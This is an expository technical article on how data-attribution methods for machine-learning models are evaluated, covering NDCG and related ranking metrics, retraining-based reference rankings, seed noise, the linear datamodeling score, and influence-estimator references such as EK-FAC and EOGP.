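# Evaluating data-attribution methods with ranking metrics such as NDCG: what the scores do and do not measure

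## Data attribution and how NDCG grades a ranking

Data attribution is the attempt to trace a trained machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Researchers pick one behaviour, such as the label a model gives a photograph or the probability it assigns to a sentence, and estimate how much each training example affected it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the uses as choosing training data, finding where a model learned a fact, defending models against attack, and valuing contributed data.

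Many methods produce such estimates. To compare them, researchers often have each method rank the training examples, then score how closely that ranking matches one they treat as correct. A common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a metric from search engine research.

### From a query to a ranking

Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) illustrate data attribution in *quanda* with a photograph and the label "gazelle". The query is the model output that someone wants to trace back to the training data, here the classifier's output on that photograph. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and n training examples and returns n real numbers. In this example, each number is the influence score of one training image. Sorting the images by score gives a ranking, with the images scored as contributing most to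 "gazelle" at the top.

The absolute value of a score represents how strongly an example affected the behaviour. The score is positive if the example reinforced the behaviour and negative if it worked against it.

Checking that the top few images show antelopes is at best a sanity check on the ranking, according to Park and colleagues, because two images can look alike without one having had much effect on how the model treats the other. Evaluators therefore want a reference ranking, an ordering of the training examples that they treat as correct. The obvious way to get one is to measure each image's leave-one-out effect, which is how far the output for "gazelle" moves when the model is retrained from scratch without that image.

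Retraining the model without each example in turn is impractical for a large training set. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, leaving out one class each time. The ten retrained models took about 207 hours, or roughly 20 hours each. Even CIFAR-10, which is tiny, has 50,000 training images, so leaving them out one by one at the same rate would take about a million hours, more than a century on the same machines. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) call retraining-based evaluation computationally prohibitive for the language models they study, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

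Being able to afford leave-one-out retraining would not settle the matter either. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary at random, and one example among many thousands usually changes the result by less than this random variation does. Bareeva and colleagues cite 2023 work that found this noise dominates leave-one-out measurements in practical deep learning.

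### How methods estimate influence without retraining

Three families of method account for most of the scores in this kind of evaluation.

Gradient similarity is the simplest method to describe. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, each measuring how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. If a training image and the query have gradients that point in similar directions, a training step on the image also lowers the loss on the query, and the image gets a high score. The score is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these inner products over several checkpoints saved during training.

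Influence functions put a correction between the two gradients. Koh and Liang brought them from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017. In the notation of Heo and colleagues, with small changes, the score of training example i is

score(i) = ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ denotes the trained parameters, f the quantity of interest (for instance, the loss on the query), ℓᵢ the loss on training example i, and ∇ the gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in every direction.

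Deng and colleagues set out how the formula follows from the leave-one-out question. If example i gets a small extra weight ε in a strictly convex training loss, the best parameters move at a rate of −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ with respect to ε. Setting ε to −1/n removes the example from the average loss, so the parameters shift by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of f gives the leave-one-out effect on f, which is about 1/n times the score. Since 1/n is the same for every example, it does not affect the ranking.

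The sign of the scores affects the ranking, and it depends on the choice of f. When f is the loss on the query, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the loss, so the example helped. The same example gets a negative score when f is the log-probability of the right answer. An evaluator who sorts the scores without checking the sign convention can reverse the ranking.

A model with two parameters illustrates how the Hessian can change a ranking. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0) and training example B has gradient (0, 1). Gradient similarity scores A at 3 and B at 1. The influence function scores A at 3/10 = 0.3 and B at 1, which reverses the order. The rest of the training data tightly constrain the high-curvature parameter, so removing A barely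 moves it.

Real models need further approximations, because H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, and for neural networks it may have no inverse. Heo and colleagues follow the usual remedy of replacing H with a better-behaved matrix, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, and adding a small constant to its diagonal. They then approximate that matrix layer by layer with EK-FAC, and the resulting scores are called EK-FAC influence. Gradients also take a lot of storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of one training example fills 16 gigabytes. Neural networks also don't meet the derivation's assumptions of a convex loss and a model at its exact optimum. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 result that influence functions in deep networks approximate a somewhat different quantity from the leave-one-out effect.

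Representation similarity doesn't use gradients. It runs the query and a training example through a network, takes the vector of internal activations or embeddings for each, and scores the example by the angle between the two vectors. Murata and colleagues use a version of this as a baseline. They embed pictures with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and compare each generated image with the average embedding of a class. On CIFAR-10 this took under a minute for 2,048 queries, against 30 to 35 hours for the gradient-based methods in the same comparison. Oddly for an attribution method, the scores for a given picture would be the same whatever the image generator had learned, because CLIP is a separate model.

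Other approaches need more compute. Some average an example's contribution over many subsets of the data, as Shapley values do, and others fit a simple model that predicts outputs from the choice of training subset. Park and colleagues estimate that these approaches require training thousands of models or more. They also found that influence functions and similarity heuristics, however convincing their top examples look, were poor predictors of how deep networks behave after retraining on part of the data, as measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

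### Why the top of the list counts most

Suppose a developer discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine, and she wants to know which training documents it learned this from. An attribution method ranks the documents, and she opens the first ten, perhaps twenty. She will find the source if it is ranked third but miss it if it is ranked 400th. It makes no difference to her whether an unrelated recipe is ranked 400,000th or 600,000th.

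Many practical uses of attribution focus on the top of the ranking. Murata and colleagues treat finding the most influential groups of training data as the main goal in copyright assessment, fair compensation and debugging. A metric for these uses should give most of its weight to the first few positions and little or none to the rest.

### The definition of NDCG@k

The calculation starts from relevance grades. Each item in the candidate pool, the set of training examples that the method has to rank, receives a grade according to its place or score in the reference ranking. A grade earns a gain. In the simplest case the gain is the grade itself, though some papers use 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1. The evaluator then walks down the method's list, divides each gain by a number that grows with the position, and stops after k items:

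DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

where g₁ is the gain of the item in first position, g₂ of the item in second, and so on. DCG stands for discounted cumulative gain. The discount 1/log₂(position + 1) is 1 at the first position, 0.631 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.289 at the tenth.

A raw DCG is hard to read, because it depends on how many relevant items exist. So the evaluator also computes the ideal DCG@k, the same sum for the best possible ordering of the whole pool, and divides:

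NDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG@k

The result lies between 0 and 1 if no gain is negative, and papers report its average over many queries. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) call the version with this logarithmic discount standard and note that the base of the logarithm cancels in the division.

Suppose that, of ten training images, three are relevant according to the reference (grade 1) and seven are not (grade 0). A method ranks relevant images first and third, and the evaluator scores only the top three positions (k = 3). The DCG is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. An ideal ranking would have relevant images in all three positions, for a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The NDCG is therefore 1.5/2.131 = 0.704.

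| Relevant images among the first three | DCG@3 | NDCG@3 | Share of the three that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1, 2 and 3 | 2.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 1.631 | 0.765 | 0.667 |
| Positions 1 and 3 | 1.500 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
| Positions 2 and 3 | 1.131 | 0.531 | 0.667 |
| Position 1 only | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.333 |

The three middle lists contain the same number of relevant images, but their NDCG scores range from 0.531 to 0.765 only because those images are at different positions. The score is the same whether the relevant image that the method missed is at position 4 or position 10. With binary grades, swapping relevant images with each other doesn't change the score either.

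The ideal DCG has to come from the whole pool. Computing it from only the three returned images lowers it to 1.631 and raises the same list's score to 0.920. If a query has no relevant image in its pool, the ideal DCG is zero and the score is undefined, so the evaluator needs a rule for this case.

NDCG also ignores everything about a method's scores except their order, as Wang and colleagues point out. Two methods that rank the images in the same order get the same NDCG, even if one gives its top image a hundred times the score of the next and the other scores them almost equally. A high NDCG is therefore not evidence of how large any example's effect was.

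### The metrics that papers report beside it

If we number the ten images by their place in the reference ranking, images 1, 2 and 3 are the relevant ones. In the worked case, with the remaining positions filled in, the method returns them in the order 1, 5, 3, 4, 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. This list gets quite different scores under the usual metrics.

| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | Share of queries for which the method and the reference have the same first item | 1 |
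| Mean reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the method's position for the reference's first item, averaged over queries | 1 |
| Precision at k | Share of the method's first k items that are relevant | 0.667 (k = 3) |
| Recall at k | Share of all relevant items that appear among the method's first k | 0.667 (k = 3) |
| NDCG@k | Discounted gain of the first k items, divided by the best possible | 0.704 (k = 3) |
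| Rank-biased overlap | Overlap of the two lists' first d items, summed over every depth d with geometrically shrinking weights | 0.561 |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the items' positions in the two full rankings | 0.891 |
| Kendall correlation | Share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders | 0.778 |

Precision and recall are equal here only because k equals the number of relevant images. Rank-biased overlap is calculated using a decay of 0.9 and the truncated formula of Murata and colleagues. With these settings, two identical rankings of ten items score 0.651 rather than 1.

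*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024), a paper on explaining the output of search engines, considers two requirements for a ranking metric. The score should never fall when an item becomes more relevant, or when a more relevant item swaps places with a less relevant one above it. The paper shows that the metrics that meet both requirements are those that can be written as a sum of gain times discount over the positions. DCG has this form, and so does precision at k, where the discount is 1/k down to position k and zero after it.

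Unlike NDCG, Spearman and Kendall correlation give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, so a method can score higher on them even if it is worse at finding the main source. This happened with Spearman when Murata and colleagues traced 320 generated pictures to 16 artistic styles. One method, which makes the model unlearn the generated picture and measures how the loss on training images changes, had a Spearman correlation of 0.147 with the reference, compared with 0.117 for CLIP similarity. But the unlearning method identified the top style correctly for 4.7% of pictures, less than the 6.25% expected from random guessing, while CLIP similarity did so for 33.8%.

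Papers often report one metric of each type. Heo and colleagues report Spearman correlation and NDCG@20. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a study of whether influence scores survive model pruning, reports Spearman correlation and recall among the top 5% of examples.

### Where the grades come from

NDCG was originally designed to grade document search. Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed it in 2002, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, because they were dissatisfied with the yes-or-no relevance judgments then in use. In TREC, the main series of public tests for search systems, one pertinent sentence was enough to make a document relevant, so an excellent system and a sloppy one could get the same score. They used relevance judgments from 0 to 3 instead, and tried the new metric on the results of 20 TREC queries.

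They discounted lower positions because readers are less likely to look at documents further down the list. Dividing by the position itself seemed to them too steep, so they divided by its logarithm. The original formula divides by log(position), without adding 1 to the position as the current formula does, and leaves positions below the base of the logarithm undiscounted. With base 2, the first two positions both count in full, and the worked case scores 1.631/2.631 = 0.620, compared with 0.704 under the current formula. Two papers that both cite the 2002 article may therefore report scores computed with different formulas.

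In search, a person reads the query and the document and grades how well the document answers the query. When these grades are missing, engineers use substitutes such as clicks or time spent on a page, as Chowdhury and colleagues describe, but they could still ask a person to check.

In data attribution, nobody can tell by looking at a training photograph what the classifier would have called the gazelle without it. The grades therefore have to come from a proxy, a measurable quantity used to produce the reference ranking in place of the effect of real interest. Murata and colleagues retrain the model without each class or style. Heo and colleagues, working with large language models, use the ranking by EK-FAC influence, which is itself an estimate. An NDCG of 0.704 would measure agreement with retrained models in the first setting and agreement between two estimates in the second.

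## Reference rankings obtained by retraining

Retraining gives the reference ranking that comes closest to answering the causal question behind data attribution, which is how a model would change if certain training data were removed. Leave-one-out effects are noisy and take a lot of compute to measure, so some researchers use leave-one-group-out (LOGO) retraining. They retrain without a whole group of examples, such as every picture of a horse, and rank the groups instead of individual examples.

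### How GUDA's reference works

Murata and colleagues built a LOGO reference for diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. A query is a picture that the model generated, and the aim is to find the group of training pictures that contributed most to it. To measure how well a model accounts for a picture, they use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which roughly measures how closely the model's denoising steps match the ideal steps for that picture. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the picture. The log-likelihood would be the natural choice, but it is too slow to compute for thousands of pictures under many models, and the ELBO is faster to compute.

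LOGO score of group k = ELBO(picture; full model) − ELBO(picture; model trained without group k)

Suppose a generated picture of a horse has an ELBO of −3,000 under the full model, −3,040 under the model trained without horses, −3,012 without deer and −2,999 without ships. Subtracting each retrained model's ELBO from the full model's gives scores of 40, 12 and −1, so horses rank first and ships last. The full model's ELBO is the same in all three subtractions, so the ranking for any one picture depends only on how unlikely the picture is under each retrained model.

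The CIFAR-10 test of GUDA, an attribution method, used 2,048 pictures generated by a model trained on all ten classes. The ELBO of each picture was computed under that model and under ten others, each trained without one of the classes, using the same random noise for every model. Training took 207 hours on a single H100 GPU, and computing the ELBOs took another 55 minutes. GUDA took about 2 hours in all, because it starts from the full model and fine-tunes it to forget one class, which takes 20 passes over the data instead of the 2,400 needed to train from scratch.

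The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and a dataset of 60 artistic styles with 400 pictures each. To limit the computation, they removed only the first 16 styles in alphabetical order, from Abstractionism to Defoliation, one at a time. Building this reference and scoring 320 pictures with it took 46 hours, compared with about 9 hours for GUDA.

The style reference takes less compute because it measures only the effect of removing a style from the fine-tuning data. Murata and colleagues say they fine-tuned each leave-one-style-out model from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion checkpoint instead of training it from scratch, which they call a practical proxy. Any cubist paintings in Stable Diffusion's original training data therefore still helped train the model "without Cubism". A low score for Cubism could mean that cubist pictures contributed little, or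 that the model had learned the style before the experiment began.

Several other substitutions remain, even though this is about as direct as a reference ranking gets.

| What one would like to know | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| Change in the log-likelihood of a picture | Change in its ELBO |
| Effect relative to an ordinary model trained on all the data | For CIFAR-10, effect relative to a model that skipped one random class in every pass |
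| Average effect over many training runs | Effect in one run per missing group |
| Effect of never training on a style | Effect of leaving it out of fine-tuning |
| Ranking of all 60 styles | Ranking of 16 of them |
| Contribution of a particular artist or picture | Contribution of a whole class or style, with every picture in exactly one group |

The skipped class in the second row is a sensible control, because a model trained without horses has 45,000 pictures per pass instead of 50,000 and would otherwise get fewer updates than the full model.

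Even with unlimited compute, retraining produces a different model, whose behaviour shows what the training procedure tends to produce from the remaining data. Retraining therefore explains why one particular set of trained parameters gave a particular output only to the extent that a fresh run would have behaved in the same way.

### Seed noise and the reliability ceiling

Fresh runs often don't behave in the same way, because each has its own random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Suppose that removing images P, Q and R lowers the log-probability of "gazelle" by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on average, and that seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Two rounds of leave-one-out retraining could easily give these results:

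| Removed image | Average effect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.030 | −0.020 | 0.090 |
| Q | 0.020 | 0.060 | −0.010 |
| R | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The images rank Q, R, P in the first round and P, R, Q in the second. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but only with the square root of the number of runs. An evaluator would need 200 runs for each image to get the standard error of the difference between P and Q down to 0.005, half the gap between them.

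Measurements on a tiny real problem suggest similar numbers. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) used a small neural network trained on a dataset about concrete. It compared the average output after removing one example with the average that an attribution method predicted. The correlation approached 0.9 as the number of seeds per average rose into the hundreds. So leave-one-out effects exist in neural networks and a method can predict them, but a reference built from a few runs may not show this.

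Noise from the random seed affects how to read results such as those in *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library with a benchmark. Using 5,000 images of handwritten digits, they trained 5,000 models with one image left out of each, first with logistic regression and then with a small neural network. Every method's scores correlated positively with the leave-one-out effects for logistic regression, but no method did well for the neural network. Logistic regression has essentially one best solution, so the seed matters little there. The poor results on the neural network may be partly due to noise in the reference, although influence functions are also less accurate for such models.

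Evaluators can cancel some of the noise by using the same random seed for the models they compare. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT2-small, an early language model, on 1,024 passages of text. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different passage. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and saw the data in the same order. Measuring the effects of 50 passages, less than 5% of a very small training set, therefore took 2,550 training runs.

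A few hundred retraining runs may not be enough to separate the methods. *RL-IF* (2026) used 256 retraining runs to estimate leave-one-out effects for an agent learning a simple grid game. TracIn correlated with these effects at 0.54, with a standard error of 0.165. The best of the paper's own methods reached 0.69, which is within one standard error of TracIn's figure.

Noise in the reference limits the score of every method, including a perfect one. If S is the variance of the true effects across examples and N the variance of the noise in a single run, then averaging R runs gives

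reliability = S / (S + N/R)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the reference that comes from the true effects. It is also the expected correlation between two references made with separate seeds. A method that returned the true effects exactly would have a correlation with the reference equal to the square root of the reliability. The table assumes that the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true effects, so N = 9S.

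| Runs averaged per example | Correlation between two such references | Correlation of a perfect method with one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With one run per example, a correlation of 0.30 would be nearly the best possible result, though it looks like a failure.

The square-root rule applies to ordinary correlation, not to NDCG. But an evaluator can estimate the ceiling for NDCG by running the retraining experiment twice with separate seeds. She turns the first set of effects into relevance grades and scores the ranking from the second set against them, using the same cutoff and candidate pool as for the methods. If the second ranking scores 0.75, a method that scores 0.72 is doing almost as well as a repeat of the experiment. A very good method could score somewhat above 0.75, because the repeat is also noisy.

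An evaluator who can run only ten seeds can correlate the average of five with the average of the other five. This correlation underestimates the reliability of the ten-seed average. If the halves correlate at r, the full average has a reliability of about 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.5 implies a reliability of about 0.67.

Murata and colleagues trained one model per missing group, so the seed noise in their reference is unknown, and a second set of CIFAR-10 models would take roughly another 200 GPU-hours. But they did check the ELBO reference against a second one, using the same eleven models to estimate the actual log-likelihoods of the 2,048 pictures with a slower procedure and ranking the classes again. Their first attempt was unreliable because randomness in the estimator and differences in how they batched the pictures flipped the sign of some effects. After they aligned these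 details and averaged over five random seeds of the estimator, the two rankings had an NDCG@3 of 0.939, but the top class was the same for only 68.3% of pictures. A method that reproduced the log-likelihood ranking perfectly would therefore name a different top class from the ELBO reference for nearly a third of pictures, even before accounting for seed noise from training.

### Why single removals miss joint effects

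A leave-one-out ranking can be free of noise and still mislead, because training examples can substitute for one another. Suppose a classifier has four training images relevant to the gazelle query. A1 and A2 are copies of the same photograph, one slightly cropped, while B and C are unrelated to them and to each other.

| Training images | Model's score for "gazelle" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25 | |
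| Without A1 | 4.20 | 0.05 |
| Without A2 | 4.21 | 0.04 |
| Without B | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Without C | 4.15 | 0.10 |
| Without A1 and A2 | 1.20 | 3.05 |

Removing either copy of the photograph, A1 or A2, barely changes the score, since the model learns the same thing from the other. Removing both takes away most of the score. Leave-one-out retraining therefore ranks the images B, C, A1, A2, which puts the most important photograph in the last two places. If the evaluator marks the top two images in this ranking as relevant, a method that returns A1 and A2 gets an NDCG@2 of 0, and a method that returns B and C gets 1.

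Adding up leave-one-out effects can also overestimate the effect of removing several documents together. If two documents each contain half of a fact and the model needs both halves to answer a question, removing either document makes the model fail, so the sum counts the same loss twice.

Grouping solves the problem for copies in the same group. The problem can recur between groups, because two similar art styles may substitute for each other just as two photographs do. Murata and colleagues list such redundancy among the limitations of their scores and do not assume that scores are additive across groups.

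Shapley values treat duplicates more fairly, because some of the subsets they average over leave out an example's copy. If B and C each contribute a fixed amount in every subset, the Shapley values are 1.53 for A1, 1.52 for A2, 1.00 for B and 0.10 for C. Computing exact values takes 2ⁿ retraining runs for n examples, as *Bergson* (2026), another attribution library, points out. That is 16 runs for four images and more than a million for twenty.

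Even Shapley values give each example a single number, which can't show how examples combine. Suppose A1 and A2 were the two halves of a fact. Alone, A1 would add only 0.05 to the score and A2 only 0.04, but together they would add 3.05. Their Shapley values would again be 1.53 and 1.52, although removing either one would now lower the score by about 3 instead of barely changing it. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that models that respond differently to subsets of the data can have identical attribution scores. It therefore measures separately how well a method predicts the output for a set, the effect of a removal, and the interactions between examples.

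### The linear datamodeling score

Most attribution methods nevertheless treat the influence of a set as the sum of its members' scores. Park and colleagues turned this assumption into a test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It works as follows for one query:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half of the full set.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
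3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

The evaluator then averages the result over queries. The gazelle example has four images, which give only six subsets of two, so the evaluator can work through every subset.

| Images kept | Measured output | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values |
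|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B | 4.11 | 1.05 | 2.53 |
| A2, B | 4.10 | 1.04 | 2.52 |
| A1, C | 3.21 | 0.15 | 1.63 |
| A2, C | 3.20 | 0.14 | 1.62 |
| A1, A2 | 3.15 | 0.09 | 3.05 |
| B, C | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| **LDS** | | **0.14** | **0.43** |

The exact leave-one-out effects would have a perfect NDCG against their own ranking, but their LDS is only 0.14. They predict the highest output for the subset {B, C}, which actually has the lowest because it contains neither copy of the photograph.

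No set of four scores could reach an LDS of 1 here. The output is higher for {A1, B} than for {A1, C}, so B would need a higher score than C. Likewise, C would need a higher score than A2 (compare {A1, C} with {A1, A2}), and A2 a higher score than B (compare {A2, C} with {B, C}). These three requirements can't all be met. An LDS below 1 can therefore result from the assumption of additivity as well as from errors in the scores or noise in the reference.

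Unlike NDCG against a leave-one-out ranking, LDS tests predictions about training sets with many examples removed at once, where an example is sometimes present without its copies. LDS also differs in that it depends on the relative sizes of the scores, because changing their proportions changes the sums even if the order of the examples stays the same.

However, it gives no special weight to the top of the ranking. It also works poorly for facts that appear many times in the data. If a large dataset contains two copies of a photograph, a random half-size subset omits both about a quarter of the time. With ten copies, a subset omits them all about once in 1,024 draws, so an evaluator with 100 subsets will probably never see what happens without that photograph.

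LDS takes much less compute than full leave-one-out retraining because the number of models doesn't grow with the number of training examples. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 models. In the handwritten-digit benchmark of Deng, Li and colleagues, LDS required training 50 models, while leave-one-out required 5,000. LDS was also more informative. No method predicted leave-one-out effects well on the neural network, but TRAK averaged over 50 models achieved a useful LDS. Removing half of the data changes the output more than removing one image, so the real effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

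Some noise remains, so evaluators often train several models on each subset. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 half-size subsets with three seeds each, or 192 models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the LDS of several methods, including TRAK and influence functions, rose when it averaged over more seeds per subset. Two papers can therefore report different LDS values for the same method because one trained more models per subset.

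*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a correction to estimate the LDS that a noise-free reference would give. To check it, the paper divides the retraining seeds into two non-overlapping sets, computes a reference value from one and applies the correction to the other. Separate seeds are good practice for any ceiling estimate. If a method's scores come from the same training runs as the reference, the two may share noise and appear to agree more than they should.

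### Removing the top of the list

In the other common test, the evaluator removes the first k examples on a method's list, retrains the model, and measures how far the output falls. In the gazelle case with k = 2, removing the top two examples in the leave-one-out ranking (B and C) lowers the score by 1.10, while removing the top two in the Shapley ranking (A1 and A2) lowers it by 3.05. The Shapley ranking is clearly better at finding what the model relied on, although its NDCG@2 against the leave-one-out reference is 0.

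*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) runs the test on image and text classifiers. It uses queries that the original model classifies correctly, 100 for each image dataset and 50 for the text dataset, so that an error after retraining is easy to see. It removes only training examples from the query's class, because some methods tend to favour that class and would otherwise gain an advantage.

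In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different loss function would improve attribution scores for language models. Using the fact-tracing benchmark FTRACE-TREX, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained with eight seeds, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero for words that the model already predicts confidently, even when those words state the fact in question. Replacing cross-entropy with the negative log-odds removes the shrinking factor. With the largest number of documents removed, this change increased the accuracy drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%.

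Unlike NDCG, this test measures an actual change in a model's behaviour, in units such as percentage points of accuracy, and needs no reference ranking. It also counts the duplicates properly, as long as the method finds all of them within the first k.

Removing a method's top k examples and retraining can underrate the method if k is smaller than the number of examples that support the answer. Suppose 50 documents state a fact and the evaluator removes ten. The model may still answer correctly, even if all ten contributed to the answer. A small drop in performance can therefore mean that the method chose badly or that k was too low, so evaluators need to try several values of k. They also need to compare the drop with that from removing k random examples, because losing any data can hurt a model. The order within the removed set doesn't affect the result, so a method gets no credit for ranking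 the main source first.

Another drawback is the amount of retraining. An LDS evaluation can reuse the same models for every method and query, but each new list of removals needs its own retraining. Testing five methods on 100 separate queries with three values of k takes 1,500 models, even with only one seed per list.

### Learning from measured subsets

Retrained models can also supply the data for training an attribution method. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with AirRep, which learns to predict which of two training subsets helps more with a given query.

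They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each. They measured each resulting model's loss on held-out queries and ranked the subsets for each query by their measured effect. They then trained a text encoder with 30 million parameters to reproduce these rankings by comparing pairs of subsets. Because the measured losses contain seed noise, they ignored pairs with nearly equal losses and gave more weight to pairs with a clear difference, up to a cap.

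AirRep scores a subset by taking a weighted average of its examples' vectors, with larger weights for examples that match the query strongly, and comparing this average with the query's vector. Because the weights add up to 1, a second copy of a strongly matching document can add little to what the first one contributed. AirRep can therefore represent redundancy, unlike a method that simply adds up the examples' scores.

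On four datasets held out of its training, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26. The best gradient-based method in the comparison, an influence-function variant called LoGra, scored 0.18 and stored 48 times as many numbers per example. The text encoder that AirRep started from scored 0.08. Training it without the weighted average raised this to 0.20, so most of the improvement came from learning on measured effects. AirRep also performed well, without further training, at predicting the behaviour of larger models of the same family, up to 7 billion parameters.

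LDS is a favourable test for AirRep because it measures what AirRep was trained to do, which is rank random subsets by their effect, only on new data. Sun and colleagues' data-selection experiment is a more independent test. For each of 66 language tasks, they fine-tuned a model on only the 1,000 training examples that a method ranked highest. Training on AirRep's selections worked about as well as training on those of the gradient-based methods or on all the data. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the approach works for pretraining, where measuring each subset's effect would take far more compute.

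NDCG would not measure how AirRep handles joint effects, because it evaluates a ranking of individual examples. When a subset contains a single example, that example's weight is 1 and the score is the inner product of two vectors, so the weighted average does not affect the ranking.

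## Reference rankings taken from another influence estimator

Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes too much compute, so researchers often evaluate a fast attribution method by using a slower influence estimator's ranking of the same examples as the reference. The score then measures how closely one estimate matches another.

### How EOGP compresses gradients

Heo and colleagues evaluated their own compression method in this way. They want to store the gradient of each training example once and reuse it for every later query, but one gradient takes up between 2 and 62 gigabytes in the larger models they study. Their method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), shortens it in three steps:

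1. Multiply the gradient by H^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature matrix, using the EK-FAC approximation. If the query gradient gets the same treatment, the influence score is just the inner product of the two, because the two factors combine into the H⁻¹ of the influence formula. Keep only the coordinates along the directions with the largest EK-FAC curvature, 262,144 for each linear layer.
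2. Run principal component analysis on the shortened gradients of 10,000 other training examples to find the directions along which they are largest. Keep the coordinates along those, for instance 2,048 per layer.
3. Record only the sign of each coordinate, plus one number per layer for their average size. The coordinates (0.9, −1.1, 1.0) become +, −, + with a scale of 1.0.

At 2,048 coordinates per layer, each example takes up 116 kilobytes with the 32-billion-parameter model, about 540,000 times less than the full gradient. The query's coordinates keep their full precision.

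Heo and colleagues also prove that, if the curvature is exact, principal component analysis gives the best linear summary of any chosen length. The best summary is the one with the smallest squared gap between compressed and uncompressed influence scores, taken at the worst query for each training example and averaged over the examples. The reference in the proof, as in the experiments, is therefore the uncompressed score rather than the effect of removing a training example.

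### Agreement with EK-FAC on OLMo 2

The main experiment used OLMo 2, open language models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. For each of 100 held-out queries, Heo and colleagues ranked 1,000 training conversations by uncompressed EK-FAC influence and used this ranking as the reference. They then calculated the Spearman correlation with the reference over all 1,000 conversations, and NDCG@20 with the reference's top 20 marked as relevant.

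EOGP reproduced the EK-FAC ranking better than the other compression methods (LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF) at equal storage, for every model size and on both metrics. Its advantage was largest at small storage limits. With less than 16 kilobytes per example, EOGP was competitive with other methods that used over 100 times as much storage. Heo and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them, so the comparison mainly shows how the methods rank.

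A high NDCG@20 in this experiment supports only the claim that the compressed scores put mostly the same conversations in the top 20 as uncompressed EK-FAC did. Heo and colleagues retrained none of these models, so the experiment does not show whether EK-FAC's scores are accurate for OLMo 2. The NDCG@20 would be the same even if removing all 20 conversations had no effect on the output.

EOGP uses the same curvature approximation as the reference, but that alone can't explain why it wins. Heo and colleagues tested this by adding the EK-FAC treatment of step 1 to LoGra and GraSS, before each method's own compression. On the 7-billion-parameter model, EOGP still scored much higher than both. Those two methods generally did worse with the EK-FAC step than without it. The control can't test EK-FAC itself, because it still uses EK-FAC as its reference.

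### The retraining check on GPT-2

To measure actual effects, Heo and colleagues used GPT-2, a much smaller model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. An uncompressed gradient for this model takes up 162 megabytes, and they tested storage budgets from 12 to 1,536 kilobytes. They measured LDS with 100 half-size training subsets whose retraining results were already public. They also removed the 50 to 300 training passages that each method ranked highest for a set of 50 validation passages, retrained with five seeds, and measured how much worse the model predicted the validation passages.

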